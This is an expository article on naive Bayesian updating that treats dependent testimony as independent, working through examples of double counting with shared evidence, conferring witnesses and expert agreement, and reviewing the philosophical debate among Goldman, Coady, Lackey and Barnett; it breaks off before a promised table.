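# Treating dependent testimony as independent evidence: naive Bayesian updating and its effects on belief

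## Bayes' rule, testimony and conditional independence

Testimony, in epistemology, is the evidence people get from what others tell them. Most of what anyone believes about distant places, past events or the findings of science comes at least partly from testimony. To work out how much a report should change a listener's opinion, formal epistemologists usually use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for revising a degree of belief in light of new evidence. The rule is easy to apply to a single report, but a listener with several reports must also judge how they relate to one another. In many formal models, the listener is assumed to treat every report as a separate piece of evidence.

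The assumption of conditional independence is often false. Hahn (2023), in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives*, gives the example of three people who each report a bear in the neighbourhood. Each may have seen it independently, or all three may be repeating what a fourth person told them. The listener may hear the same words either way, but three independent sightings should change her belief more than one sighting reported three times. If she responds identically in both cases, she risks giving the fourth person's report its full weight three times.

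### Odds and likelihood ratios

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. Write H for the hypothesis that there is a bear about, and P(H) for the listener's credence in it. Bayes' rule has several equivalent forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets side by side, and the handiest for testimony uses odds. The odds of H are P(H) divided by P(not-H), so a credence of 0.75 is the same thing as odds of 3 to 1. To get back from odds to a credence, divide the odds by the odds plus one. When the agent learns some evidence E, the rule is:

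odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The upright bar reads "given". The last factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain it with a new pregnancy test. The maker tries the test on many women, some pregnant and some not, and records how often it comes out positive in each group. The frequency among pregnant women estimates the hit rate, and the frequency among the others estimates the false positive rate. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. If the ratio were 1, the test would come out positive equally often in both groups, and a positive result should not change anyone's belief about whether a woman is pregnant.

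A witness's report can serve as evidence in the same way as a test result. Suppose a neighbour says there is a bear, and she is right 75% of the time whether or not there is one. She then reports a bear with probability 0.75 if there is one and 0.25 if there is not, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. A listener who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, moves to 3 to 1, a credence of 75%. If a second, equally reliable neighbour says the same, the listener multiplies by 3 again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. A third such report takes the odds to 27 to 1, about 96%.

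How fast the credence climbs depends a good deal on how accurate the witnesses are. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow use three levels of accuracy in their simulations, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.75. Agreeing reports at those levels have the following effect on a listener who starts at 50% and multiplies.

| Accuracy of each witness | Likelihood ratio | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
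| 0.55 | 1.22 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.66 | 1.94 | 66% | 79% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 75% | 90% | 96% |

The result also depends on the prior odds. Bears are rare in most neighbourhoods, so a listener might reasonably start at odds of 1 to 99 that there is a bear. The same three reports from 75% witnesses then bring her to 27 to 99, a credence of about 21%. She and the undecided listener reach very different credences, though both multiplied their odds by 27. The odds form separates the prior from the evidence, so people who disagree about how likely a bear was at the start can still agree on how strongly the reports support there being one.

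Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends thinking in log-odds mainly because it gives a better grasp of the strength of evidence, and the bear case shows this. With logarithms to base 3, even odds become 0, odds of 3 to 1 become 1, 9 to 1 become 2 and 27 to 1 become 3. Each neighbour who reports a bear adds one unit, and each equally reliable neighbour who denies it subtracts one. The order in which they speak makes no difference. A listener who multiplies likelihood ratios is therefore just counting the witnesses on each side, giving them different weights if they differ in reliability.

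### What the multiplication takes for granted

By the time the second neighbour speaks, the listener has already heard the first. Call the two reports R1 and R2. Bayes' rule, applied strictly, asks for the likelihood ratio of R2 in the light of R1:

P(R2 | H and R1) / P(R2 | not-H and R1)

The listener who multiplied by 3 a second time used something simpler, P(R2 | H) / P(R2 | not-H), the ratio the second report would have had on its own. She is entitled to the substitution if the two reports are conditionally independent given the truth about H, which means that both of these equations hold:

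P(R2 | H and R1) = P(R2 | H)

P(R2 | not-H and R1) = P(R2 | not-H)

Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis H is true, learning one report does not change the probability of the other. With more than two reports, the probability of any set of them given H must equal the product of their separate probabilities given H, and the same must hold given not-H.

Suppose there is no bear, only a large dog at dusk. If Anna and Ben each look out of their own window and each has a one in four chance of mistaking the dog for a bear, whether Anna makes the mistake doesn't affect the probability that Ben does, so the second equation holds. But if both repeat whatever the woman at the corner shop tells them, then once Anna has reported a bear, the probability that Ben will too rises from 0.25 to nearly 1. The equation fails, and his report should have a likelihood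 ratio close to 1, not the 3 that the listener used.

Conditional independence is easy to confuse with unconditional independence, which requires the probability of both reports together to equal the product of their separate probabilities, without conditioning on H. Good witnesses routinely violate that condition. For example, the undecided listener may hear from two neighbours, Anna and Ben, who watch the same garden from separate windows. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Ben will report a bear is 50%. After Anna reports one, the listener's credence in the bear is 75%, so the probability that Ben will report one is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. Anna's report makes Ben's more likely, even though the two have never met, because both reports depend on whether there is a bear in the garden.

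The point is general. If two reports are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by

P(H) × P(not-H) × (h1 − f1) × (h2 − f2)

where h and f are the hit rate and false positive rate of each witness. In the example this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. The excess vanishes only if the listener was already certain or if one of the witnesses is worthless, with a hit rate no different from the false positive rate. So for an undecided listener, two informative reports cannot be independent in both senses at once. Fleck, in *Naive Bayes*, a set of lecture notes on artificial intelligence, tells students that plain independence rarely holds and that the conditional kind is the more useful notion. For testimony it is also the relevant one. Agreement between witnesses is no sign by itself that anything is wrong, since witnesses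 who track the truth will tend to agree. Trouble comes from agreement over and above what the truth explains.

That surplus can arise in more than one way. One source may have talked to another. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), two coworkers recommend a new coffee shop, but only one has been there, and the other heard about it from the first. Sources can also depend on each other without communicating. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues, 2025) describes a carnival visitor who wants to win a toy panda. Two friends each saw somebody win one at the red booth, and a third friend saw somebody win one at the yellow booth. Red looks better by two to one, but if the first two friends saw the same winner, the evidence for the booths is equal. *The problem of dependency*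 (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) adds a third way, with the example of a patient who has two diagnoses that agree. The doctors may have conferred or read the same test results, but they may also have had similar training and so be prone to similar mistakes.

### Why modellers assume it anyway

The main attraction of conditional independence is that a modeller has to specify far fewer probabilities. Three yes-or-no reports can come out in eight ways. Without assumptions about how the reports are related, the modeller needs a probability for each of the eight if there is a bear, and another eight if there is none. Each set must sum to 1, so seven probabilities are enough for each truth value of H. In general, n reports require 2^n − 1 probabilities for each truth value. Under conditional independence they require only n, one per witness, because the probability of any combination is a product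 of the individual ones. That is 10 instead of 1,023 for ten witnesses, and 30 instead of more than a billion for thirty.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado recount that much of the scepticism towards probability theory in artificial intelligence research in the 1970s and 1980s came from the difficulty of applying Bayes' rule to many variables that depend on each other. Around 1980, statisticians and philosophers worked out how assuming conditional independence could reduce this complexity, and later in the decade researchers turned the idea into a practical tool, the Bayesian network.

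A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a node with a table of probabilities. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and each node's table gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows into it. Pilditch and colleagues illustrate this with a lawn that may be wet because of rain or a sprinkler. Arrows run from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "lawn", so the lawn's table has to cover four cases: both, neither, or either one alone. The sprinkler runs on a timer, so no arrow joins it to the rain, and leaving out that arrow saves working out how often the two coincide. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node, a restriction that matters when modelling people who talk back and forth.

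In a network for the independent bear sightings, an arrow runs from H to each of the three reports, and there are no other arrows. This network takes seven numbers, one for the prior credence and two for each witness. The network for the rumour from the corner shop has an extra node for the shopkeeper's report. An arrow runs from H to that node, and three more run from it to the neighbours' reports, so this network takes nine numbers. A description of H and the three reports with no independence assumptions would take fifteen.

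Allowing for every conceivable dependence would require too many probabilities, but a modeller who already knows about a dependence may need only a few more to include it, as with the shopkeeper, who adds two. A listener usually doesn't know that there was a shopkeeper. Hahn has this ignorance in mind, along with the size of real networks, in calling the simplification clearly false but necessary in practice.

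### The naive Bayesian agent

A naive Bayesian agent updates by Bayes' rule but treats all reports as conditionally independent, whether or not they are. Hahn describes such agents as making this assumption both about different sources and about the same source at different times. If a neighbour mentions a bear on Monday and again on Tuesday, the agent treats these as two independent reports and multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio for each. Hahn and colleagues use such agents in their simulated societies "by computational necessity". Their model derives from the philosopher Erik Olsson's network model, in which the assumption is called source independence.

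Fränken and colleagues formally model naive learning in a group. Their naive learner sees other people's judgments but not the evidence behind them, and infers from each judgment the evidence that probably produced it. This inference is sensible, but the learner mistakenly assumes that nobody in the group has seen anyone else's judgment. Their idealised rational learner makes the same inference but knows who can see whose judgments, so it attributes part of what a person says to what that person has already heard.

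The word "naive" comes from computer science and statistics. A naive Bayes classifier sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and genuine mail, by multiplying together the evidence from each feature as though the features were independent within a class. Statisticians have also called the method "idiot's Bayes". Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, examined the folklore that this simple rule often does better than sophisticated ones, even though its independence assumption is typically false. They reviewed the data and the theoretical explanations for its success.

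That record gives only limited reassurance about testimony, because a classifier can put an item in the right class with badly wrong probabilities, as long as they fall on the right side of the decision threshold. A listener who is 96% sure of the bear when she should be 75% sure would make no classification error. But the probability itself matters if she has to decide whether to cancel a children's party or pass the story on as established fact.

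Naivety in this sense is separate from trust, which is an agent's own estimate of how reliable a source is, so a naive agent need not be gullible. She may trust her neighbours very little and give each report a likelihood ratio of 1.1, but she is still naive if she multiplies her odds by 1.1 every time she hears the same rumour. She makes no error of this kind when the reports really are conditionally independent, or when there is only one report. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Learning* points out that a naive Bayes model involves no independence assumption until there is a second observation to combine with the first.

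Misjudging how far to trust a source is, in one respect, a less serious error than wrongly assuming that sources are independent. According to Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, an agent can noticeably misjudge the quality of her evidence and her beliefs will still converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, provided that she is right about which way each piece of evidence points and that the pieces are independent. A naive agent never checks the second condition. Her model gives no probability to her neighbours having talked to one another, so she never suspects it, however many of them tell her the same story.

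## How one piece of evidence gets counted several times

Double counting means giving one piece of evidence its full weight more than once because it arrives by several routes. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote Morris's 1986 observation that experts in a field often share data and training and discuss their views openly. Any of these can lead a naive Bayesian agent to give the experts' agreement too much weight, though the size of the error varies greatly.

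### Shared evidence, conferring and shared background

*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) describes an experiment in which an insurer wants to know whether a warehouse fire was arson. Eric, a forensic investigator, examines an oil-soaked rag from the site and reports that it was. A second investigator, Robert, then reports arson too. The experiment varied how other investigators' reports relate to Eric's. Robert may have examined the same rag (shared evidence), read Eric's report before writing his own (a form of conferring), or worked for the same company and tended to interpret evidence as Eric does (shared background). Any one of these can hold without the others. In one version, Robert works for a different company and examines the electrical wiring, but he has read Eric's report.

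The three kinds of dependence look different in a Bayesian network. When the investigators share evidence, the rag stands between the hypothesis (arson) and the two reports, as the shopkeeper did in the bear rumour. When they confer, an arrow runs from the hypothesis to each report, and another runs from Eric's report to Robert's. A shared background needs an extra node for the quality of the training, with arrows to the reliability of each investigator. No arrow joins the training to the arson, because the training has no bearing on whether somebody set fire to this warehouse.

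They also go wrong in different ways. If the rag is misleading, perhaps because a mechanic dropped it there a week earlier, it will probably mislead everyone who examines it. If Eric makes a mistake, only those who read his report are likely to repeat it. If the company teaches an unsound method, its investigators tend to make similar mistakes even when they examine different objects and never speak to each other. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) classes a shared background as a partial dependence.

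### Two reports of one forecast

Pilditch and colleagues give a numerical example of shared evidence in *The problem of dependency*. A listener wants to know whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow, and she initially puts the chance at 50%. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not a storm is coming. She hasn't seen a forecast, but her friends Alex and Jessie have, and each tells her to expect a storm. The published results imply that each friend reports a forecast correctly 80% of the time and reports the opposite the other 20%.

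If a storm is coming, Alex could report one because the forecast was right and he passed it on correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or because the forecast was wrong and he reported the opposite (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total probability of 0.68. If no storm is coming, he could still report one because the forecast was wrong and he passed it on correctly (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), or because it was right and he reported the opposite (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), for a total of 0.32. His report of a storm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.32, or 2.125, and raises the listener's probability of a storm from 50% to 68%.

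If Jessie read a different forecast, her report is conditionally independent of his and has the same likelihood ratio. The listener multiplies 2.125 by 2.125 and gets odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%.

If Jessie read the same forecast as Alex, the listener has to work out how probable it is that both would report a storm on the strength of one forecast:

storm coming: 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52

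no storm coming: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

The two reports together have a likelihood ratio of 0.52/0.16, or 3.25, which raises her credence to 76%. A naive agent reaches 82% whether or not the friends have read the same forecast, so when they have, her credence is about five percentage points too high.

Jessie's report still adds something in the second case. It multiplies the odds by 3.25/2.125, or about 1.5, because it helps check whether Alex passed the forecast on correctly. After hearing Alex alone, the listener should be 80% sure that the forecast was for a storm, and after hearing Jessie too she should be 94% sure. Discarding every dependent report would therefore also be a mistake. Pilditch and colleagues criticise a rule from the study of argument for this reason. Under this rule, people should believe a conclusion as strongly as the best of several independent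 testimonies supports it, but only as strongly as the weakest does if the testimonies depend on each other. When two friends are equally reliable, both halves of the rule give 68%, which is too low whether the friends read the same forecast or separate ones.

The size of the naive agent's error depends on how accurately people pass on information. If Alex and Jessie always passed on the forecast correctly, one report would justify 80% confidence and a second report of the same forecast would add nothing, but the naive agent would go to 94%. If they passed it on correctly only 60% of the time, the right answer and the naive one would both round to 62%. When reporters are that unreliable, the second report mostly provides new information about what the forecast said, so counting it in full causes little error at first.

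### Ten reports and the ceiling

With more friends the gap widens. The naive agent multiplies her odds by 2.125 for each friend who reports a storm. If n friends have all read the same forecast, the correct likelihood ratio for their reports together is

(4^(n+1) + 1) / (4^n + 4)

which is 2.125 for one friend and 3.25 for two, as before, and gets closer and closer to 4 as n grows.

| Friends reporting a storm | Naive agent | Correct credence if all read one forecast |
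|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 91% | 79% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 80.0% |

After ten reports the naive agent's odds are nearly 1,900 to 1, when they should be 4 to 1. If she had read five separate forecasts herself and all five had predicted a storm, her odds would be 1,024 to 1, so she has given one forecast more weight than she should give five.

The correct credence stops at 80% because the friends' reports are evidence about the storm only through the forecast. Ten reports can make the listener practically certain that the forecast was for a storm, but even if she had read it herself, she should be only 80% sure of a storm, since the forecast is 80% accurate. The naive agent's credence passes 80% after two reports.

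The same limit applies whenever reports depend on the hypothesis only through one shared piece of evidence. Their joint likelihood ratio is then a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for the possible values of that evidence, which here are 4 for a forecast of a storm and 1/4 for a forecast of no storm. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no number of reports can support the storm more strongly than a forecast of a storm would.

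Conferring need not impose such a limit, because a source who has heard from someone else may also have examined the evidence herself. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, consider two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who examine a plane crash for signs of sabotage. Each has a 20% error rate when working alone, and the prior probability of sabotage is 50%. Two independent reports of sabotage have a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which raises the probability to 94%. Now suppose Bailey reads Campbell's report first, which halves her error rate if Campbell is right and doubles it if Campbell is wrong. The probability that both report sabotage is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if there was sabotage and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if there was none. The likelihood ratio falls to 9 and the probability of sabotage to 90%. The halving and doubling are assumptions made for the example, and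 the paper leaves open how to adjust such error rates. With other assumptions or other patterns of report, dependence can even strengthen the evidence.

### Why a correlation coefficient is not enough

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For testimony, it is more useful to measure the correlation with the truth held fixed, because witnesses who track the truth will agree even without a shared source. When a storm is coming and both friends have read the same forecast, each reports a storm with probability 0.68, and both report one with probability 0.52. If their reports were independent, both would report a storm with probability 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46. The correlation is 0.26, and it is the same when no storm is coming.

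Quite different arrangements can produce these same figures. Suppose that Alex and Jessie read separate forecasts, but about 26% of the time Jessie ignores hers and repeats what Alex said. Or suppose that they share no forecast and never speak, but went to the same school of meteorology. The school is equally likely to have been good, in which case its pupils' reports are right 92% of the time, or bad, in which case they are right only 44% of the time. In each arrangement, each friend is right with probability 0.68, the correlation is 0.26, and two reports of a storm should raise an undecided listener's confidence in a storm to 76%. A researcher who collected one report from each member of many such pairs would find the same frequencies under any of these arrangements.

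The difference appears with more friends, so the table extends each arrangement to ten people. In the conferring case, each speaker repeats the previous one about 26% of the time and otherwise reads a forecast of his own.

| Source of the dependence | Two reports of a storm | Ten reports of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence: one forecast for all | 76% | 80% |
| Conferring: some repeat the previous speaker | 76% | 99.0% |
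| Shared background: one school for all | 76% | 99.3% |
| None | 82% | 99.95% |

If ten friends all read the same forecast, they add no further evidence once the listener knows what it said. If the friends sometimes repeat each other, most have still read a forecast of their own, so additional friends still provide new evidence. In the school example, pupils who are right only 44% of the time would hardly ever all agree, so agreement among ten is a sign that the school was good. A listener who knew only the correlation between two friends could not tell whether agreement among ten justified 80% or 99% confidence. Pilditch and colleagues make the same general point that several causal structures can explain the same observations but predict different ones in other circumstances.

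Numerical estimates raise a similar problem. In Broomell and Budescu's model, every expert sees the same cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, and forms a weighted average of them with some random error. The correlation between two experts' opinions depends on the number of cues, the correlation between the cues, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the experts' weights are, and the amount of random error. With two uncorrelated cues, the opinions of two experts who weight them identically have a correlation of 0.5 if their random error varies as much as the weighted average. The opinions of two experts who make no random errors also have a correlation of 0.5 if one puts 79% of the weight on the first cue and the other puts 79% on the second. A listener who knew the weights could work out both cues exactly from the error-free opinions, but from the noisy ones she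 would get only two rough estimates of a single average.

### The equivalent number of independent sources

There is a standard case in which the correlation does settle how much a group of sources is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, consider sources that estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and ask how many independent sources would be equally informative. Suppose that the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that they all have the same variance, and that every pair of them has the same correlation r. Then n dependent sources are worth as much as this many independent ones:

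n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance s² and the errors are independent, the average of m estimates has variance s²/m. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the errors cancel less well, and the average of n estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

With r = 0.2, ten sources count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6. As n grows the figure approaches 1/r, so no number of such sources can count as more than 5.

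| Correlation r | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler describe the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The bounds arise for much the same reason as the 80% ceiling on the storm. Each error can be split into a part common to all the sources and a part specific to one source. Averaging over many sources removes the specific parts but leaves the common part. With r = 0.2, the common part makes up a fifth of the variance, so even an average of infinitely many sources is only five times as precise as a single source.

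*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same bound of 1/r for credences when a large group of experts is equally correlated. In that model, any number of exact copies of one expert are worth no more than the original. If the experts' evidence is normally distributed with equal correlations, a listener who starts at even odds should add up their log-odds and divide the total by 1 + (n − 1)r. Suppose ten experts are each 75% sure of something, which is odds of 3 to 1, and r = 0.2. A naive agent raises 3 to the power of 10 and ends up 99.998% sure. The correct exponent is about 3.6, which gives 98%.

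The storm example doesn't meet the formula's conditions, because its reports are either yes or no. With the example's correlation of 0.26, the formula is still close for two friends, giving 77% when the correct figure is 76%. But for ten friends it gives 90%, which is above the ceiling of 80%.

The right r is also hard to find in practice. Clemen and Winkler's r is the correlation between experts' errors, but Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts' forecasts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, forecasting its advertising pages, had a mean correlation of 0.60, and other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu take such figures to suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. However, forecasters who are all nearly right will make similar forecasts even if their small errors are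 unrelated, so a high correlation between forecasts doesn't show by itself that a tenth expert isn't worth consulting.

### Too extreme, or on the wrong side of one half

A naive agent who hears ten people repeat the same forecast is right to expect a storm but wrong to be almost certain of it. Suppose she would call off an outdoor wedding only if she thought a storm was at least 90% likely. She would call it off after three reports, while a listener who knew that everyone had read the same forecast would never reach 90%.

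Double counting can also lead a naive agent to believe something that her evidence makes unlikely. Suppose that three neighbours report a bear, all repeating the woman at the corner shop, while two others have looked for themselves and report that there is none. The shopkeeper and the two who looked are each right 75% of the time. The naive agent counts three witnesses against two, which gives odds of 3 to 1 and a credence of 75% that there is a bear. But only three people have looked, and two of them saw no bear, so the odds should be 1 to 3 and the credence 25%.

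*Shared Evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2019) describes a more evenly balanced case. Four laboratory technicians look for a marker of disease in a patient's cell samples. Two examine the same sample and report the marker, while the other two each examine a separate sample and report no marker. A naive agent who starts with 50% credence in the disease counts two reports on each side and stays at 50%. If the samples are 90% accurate and the technicians 80%, as the paper assumes, the correct credence is about 42%.

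Repeated reports can also overwhelm a prior. Suppose the friends report a storm in a dry season, when the listener gives a storm only a 1% chance. Ten reports of one forecast should raise her estimate to about 4%, but a naive agent, who treats the reports as independent, raises it to 95%.

Counting repeated evidence as new can move an agent's credence to the wrong side of 50% if some pieces of evidence reach her more often than others, or if the repeated evidence opposes her prior. If she started at even odds and heard every piece of evidence five times, her log-odds would be five times what they should be but would still have the right sign.

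Double counting shifts estimates of how often something happens in the same way. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) imagine a two-person hiring committee, Ahmed and Beatrice, trying to predict how often a television developer's shows will succeed. Ahmed knows of six successes and two failures, and Beatrice knows of two successes and six failures. Both start with a uniform prior, which is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. Adding up their observations gives eight successes and eight failures, and an estimate of 50%. But two of the failures Ahmed and Beatrice know of are the same shows. Counting those once leaves eight successes and six failures, and the estimate rises to 9/16, or 56%.

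Ahmed and Beatrice can make this correction because they compare lists; they could not work it out from their estimates alone. Suppose two people have each seen ten shows, seven of them successes, and each estimates the success rate at 70%. Ignoring the prior, the combined rate is 7/13, or 54%, if they saw the same seven successes but different failures, and 14/17, or 82%, if they saw the same three failures but different successes.

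Two sources can even agree when their combined evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, model each expert's information as a sum of separate pieces, some of them shared with other experts. For example, suppose Anna has heard from five witnesses, each right 75% of the time, of whom three reported a bear and two denied it. She is rightly 75% sure that there is a bear. Ben has heard from the same three who reported it and from two different people who denied it, so he is also 75% sure. A naive agent who hears both opinions becomes 90% sure. But Anna and Ben have heard from only seven witnesses between them, three who reported the bear and four who denied it, so the correct credence is 25%. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that experts should explain their beliefs as well as state them, so that whoever combines the opinions can see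 which pieces of information the experts share.

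## What agreement between dependent witnesses is worth

A layperson who can't follow a dispute between experts may count how many are on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when this is justified. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she trusts. If most other experts agree with one of the two, she seems to have a reason to agree too. The strength of that reason depends on how the other experts formed their opinions.

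### The guru's followers

Goldman's main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so they are exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman argues that the followers deserve no weight, though each would deserve as much as the guru if every reliable believer added support. X means that the guru believes a hypothesis H, and Y means that a follower believes it.

1. How far the two beliefs together should move the novice depends on their joint likelihood ratio, P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H).
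2. By the rules of probability, this equals the guru's own ratio, P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), multiplied by P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).
3. A blind follower believes H whenever the guru does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the second fraction are therefore 1.
4. The second fraction is then 1 as well, and the joint ratio is the same as the guru's alone.

The follower doesn't have to copy every time. If he adopts the guru's opinion 80% of the time, or 40%, the fraction is still 1 as long as the figure is the same when the guru is right as when he is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For Y to add support, the follower must be more likely to share the guru's belief when it is true than when it is false:

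P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H)

This can happen in two ways. The second believer may have reached H separately, for instance by running his own experiment. Or he may have heard the first believer's reasons, looked for objections to them, and agreed only after finding that the objections failed.

Goldman thinks a novice may often presume this much about scientists, since they often criticise each other. But the inequality implies only that a second opinion adds some evidence. A naive Bayesian agent gives that opinion the full weight it would have on its own, which is correct only if the opinions are fully conditionally independent. When experts are divided, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks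 creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

In a footnote, he reports a suggestion from the philosopher John Pollock that would make counting heads the default. Pollock holds that people may treat a factor they know nothing about as irrelevant until they learn otherwise. A novice who knows of no link between two experts could then assume that, if H is true, one expert's belief in H does not change the probability that the other believes it. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how likely the experts are to believe H if it is false, and in that case one expert's mistake may spread to the other. The default would have to cover that case too, and a novice usually has some reason to doubt that the experts are independent, such as knowing that experts in one field read the same journals.

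### Followers who choose their source

In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady replied that Goldman's formal argument for his principle rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt recount Coady's example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe whatever he says about the weather. They may know nothing about meteorology but could still be good judges of meteorologists, so their agreement is a reason to trust him.

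Some numbers help to test this. Suppose that a listener thinks rain is as likely as not. She also thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, in which case he is right 90% of the time, or worthless, in which case he is right half the time. His forecast of rain takes her to 70%. Her neighbour never looks at the sky. He repeats the forecasts of a good forecaster with probability 0.8 and those of a worthless one with probability 0.2, and otherwise says nothing. The probability that the forecaster predicts rain and the neighbour repeats it is:

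rain coming: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.41

no rain coming: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Her credence in rain should therefore rise from 70% to 82%, even though the neighbour's only evidence about the weather is the forecast. Coady is right that such a follower's agreement can count as evidence. A second neighbour who judges forecasters independently and equally well would raise her credence to 88%, but no number of such neighbours could raise it above 90%, because even a good forecaster is wrong one time in ten.

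The example is still compatible with the likelihood-ratio test. Once the forecaster has predicted rain, the neighbour repeats the prediction with probability 0.59 if rain is coming and 0.30 if it isn't, because a true forecast is more likely to have come from a good forecaster. The neighbour therefore satisfies Goldman's inequality. The case refutes the idea that people who take their opinion entirely from one source never add support, but the formula holds if the listener's probabilities reflect her doubts about the forecaster. If she had already known that the neighbour had approved of the forecaster and would repeat whatever the forecaster said, the forecast alone would have raised her probability of rain to 82%, and hearing the neighbour repeat it would not have changed that probability.

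A naive agent would overshoot here too. On its own, the neighbour's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.41/0.09, or about 4.6. Multiplying this by the forecaster's 7/3 brings her belief to 91%, which is higher than it should be even if she were certain that the forecaster was good.

### Careful copying

In 2013 Jennifer Lackey argued more broadly against the view that dependent beliefs carry no weight of their own. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) explains her argument with a logic exam. A student who is stuck looks at her friends' answers. Beth and Chad wrote p, and a third friend wrote not-p. All three are about equally good at logic, but the student saw Chad copy Beth.

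Lackey would ask how Chad copied Beth's answer. He may have relied on her autonomously, meaning that he considered whether she was reliable and watched for signs that her answer was wrong. In that case, Lackey argues, his agreement adds support. If he copied as blindly as a small child believes its parents, his answer adds nothing, because he has not formed his belief rationally. He is then not the others' epistemic peer (their equal in evidence and reasoning), and the student can disregard him for that reason. Lackey concludes that neither case requires a principle that discounts the dependent beliefs of peers.

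Barnett points out that this depends on what makes people peers. If Beth is usually right and Chad always copies her, he is as accurate as she is, so he is still her peer if peers are defined by accuracy. The student would then need a principle about dependence after all to explain why Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's.

His other objection does not depend on the definition. It uses a case in which two methods for telling the sex of a chicken are each right 90% of the time and impossible to misapply. Dawn uses the first and judges a chicken to be female. Millions of people use the second and judge it to be male. Each is as rational and accurate as Dawn, and they need not have met or copied anyone. Yet an onlooker who knows all this should be 50% sure that the chicken is male, because one of two equally good methods has failed. A naive agent would be 90% sure if two people used the second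 method, and practically certain if ten did. This is a hard case for Lackey, since everyone in it thinks for themselves and the extra millions still add no evidence.

In Barnett's view, the value of agreement depends on whether the listener could have expected it in advance. A second person's belief depends completely on a first person's if the listener, knowing how both form their opinions, could be certain that the second would hold the belief if the first did. This covers the chicken case and blind copying. It also separates two kinds of careful copying. If Chad checks Beth's answers but is known never to change one, his checking gives the student no evidence. But if he sometimes finds mistakes, she learns from his agreement that he didn't find one this time.

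Certainty alone is too strict a test, as another example from the same paper shows. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answer can't be predicted with certainty, and if Beth is right five times out of six, he is right 72% of the time. But once the student has seen Beth's answer, she learns only about the die from Chad's. Barnett treats Chad's answer as a mixture of Beth's opinion, which the student already has, and an irrelevant die roll. Goldman's ratio gives the result directly, since Chad copies Beth with probability 5/6 whether or not she is right.

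In the table, Beth is right five times out of six and the student starts at even odds. Both friends write p.

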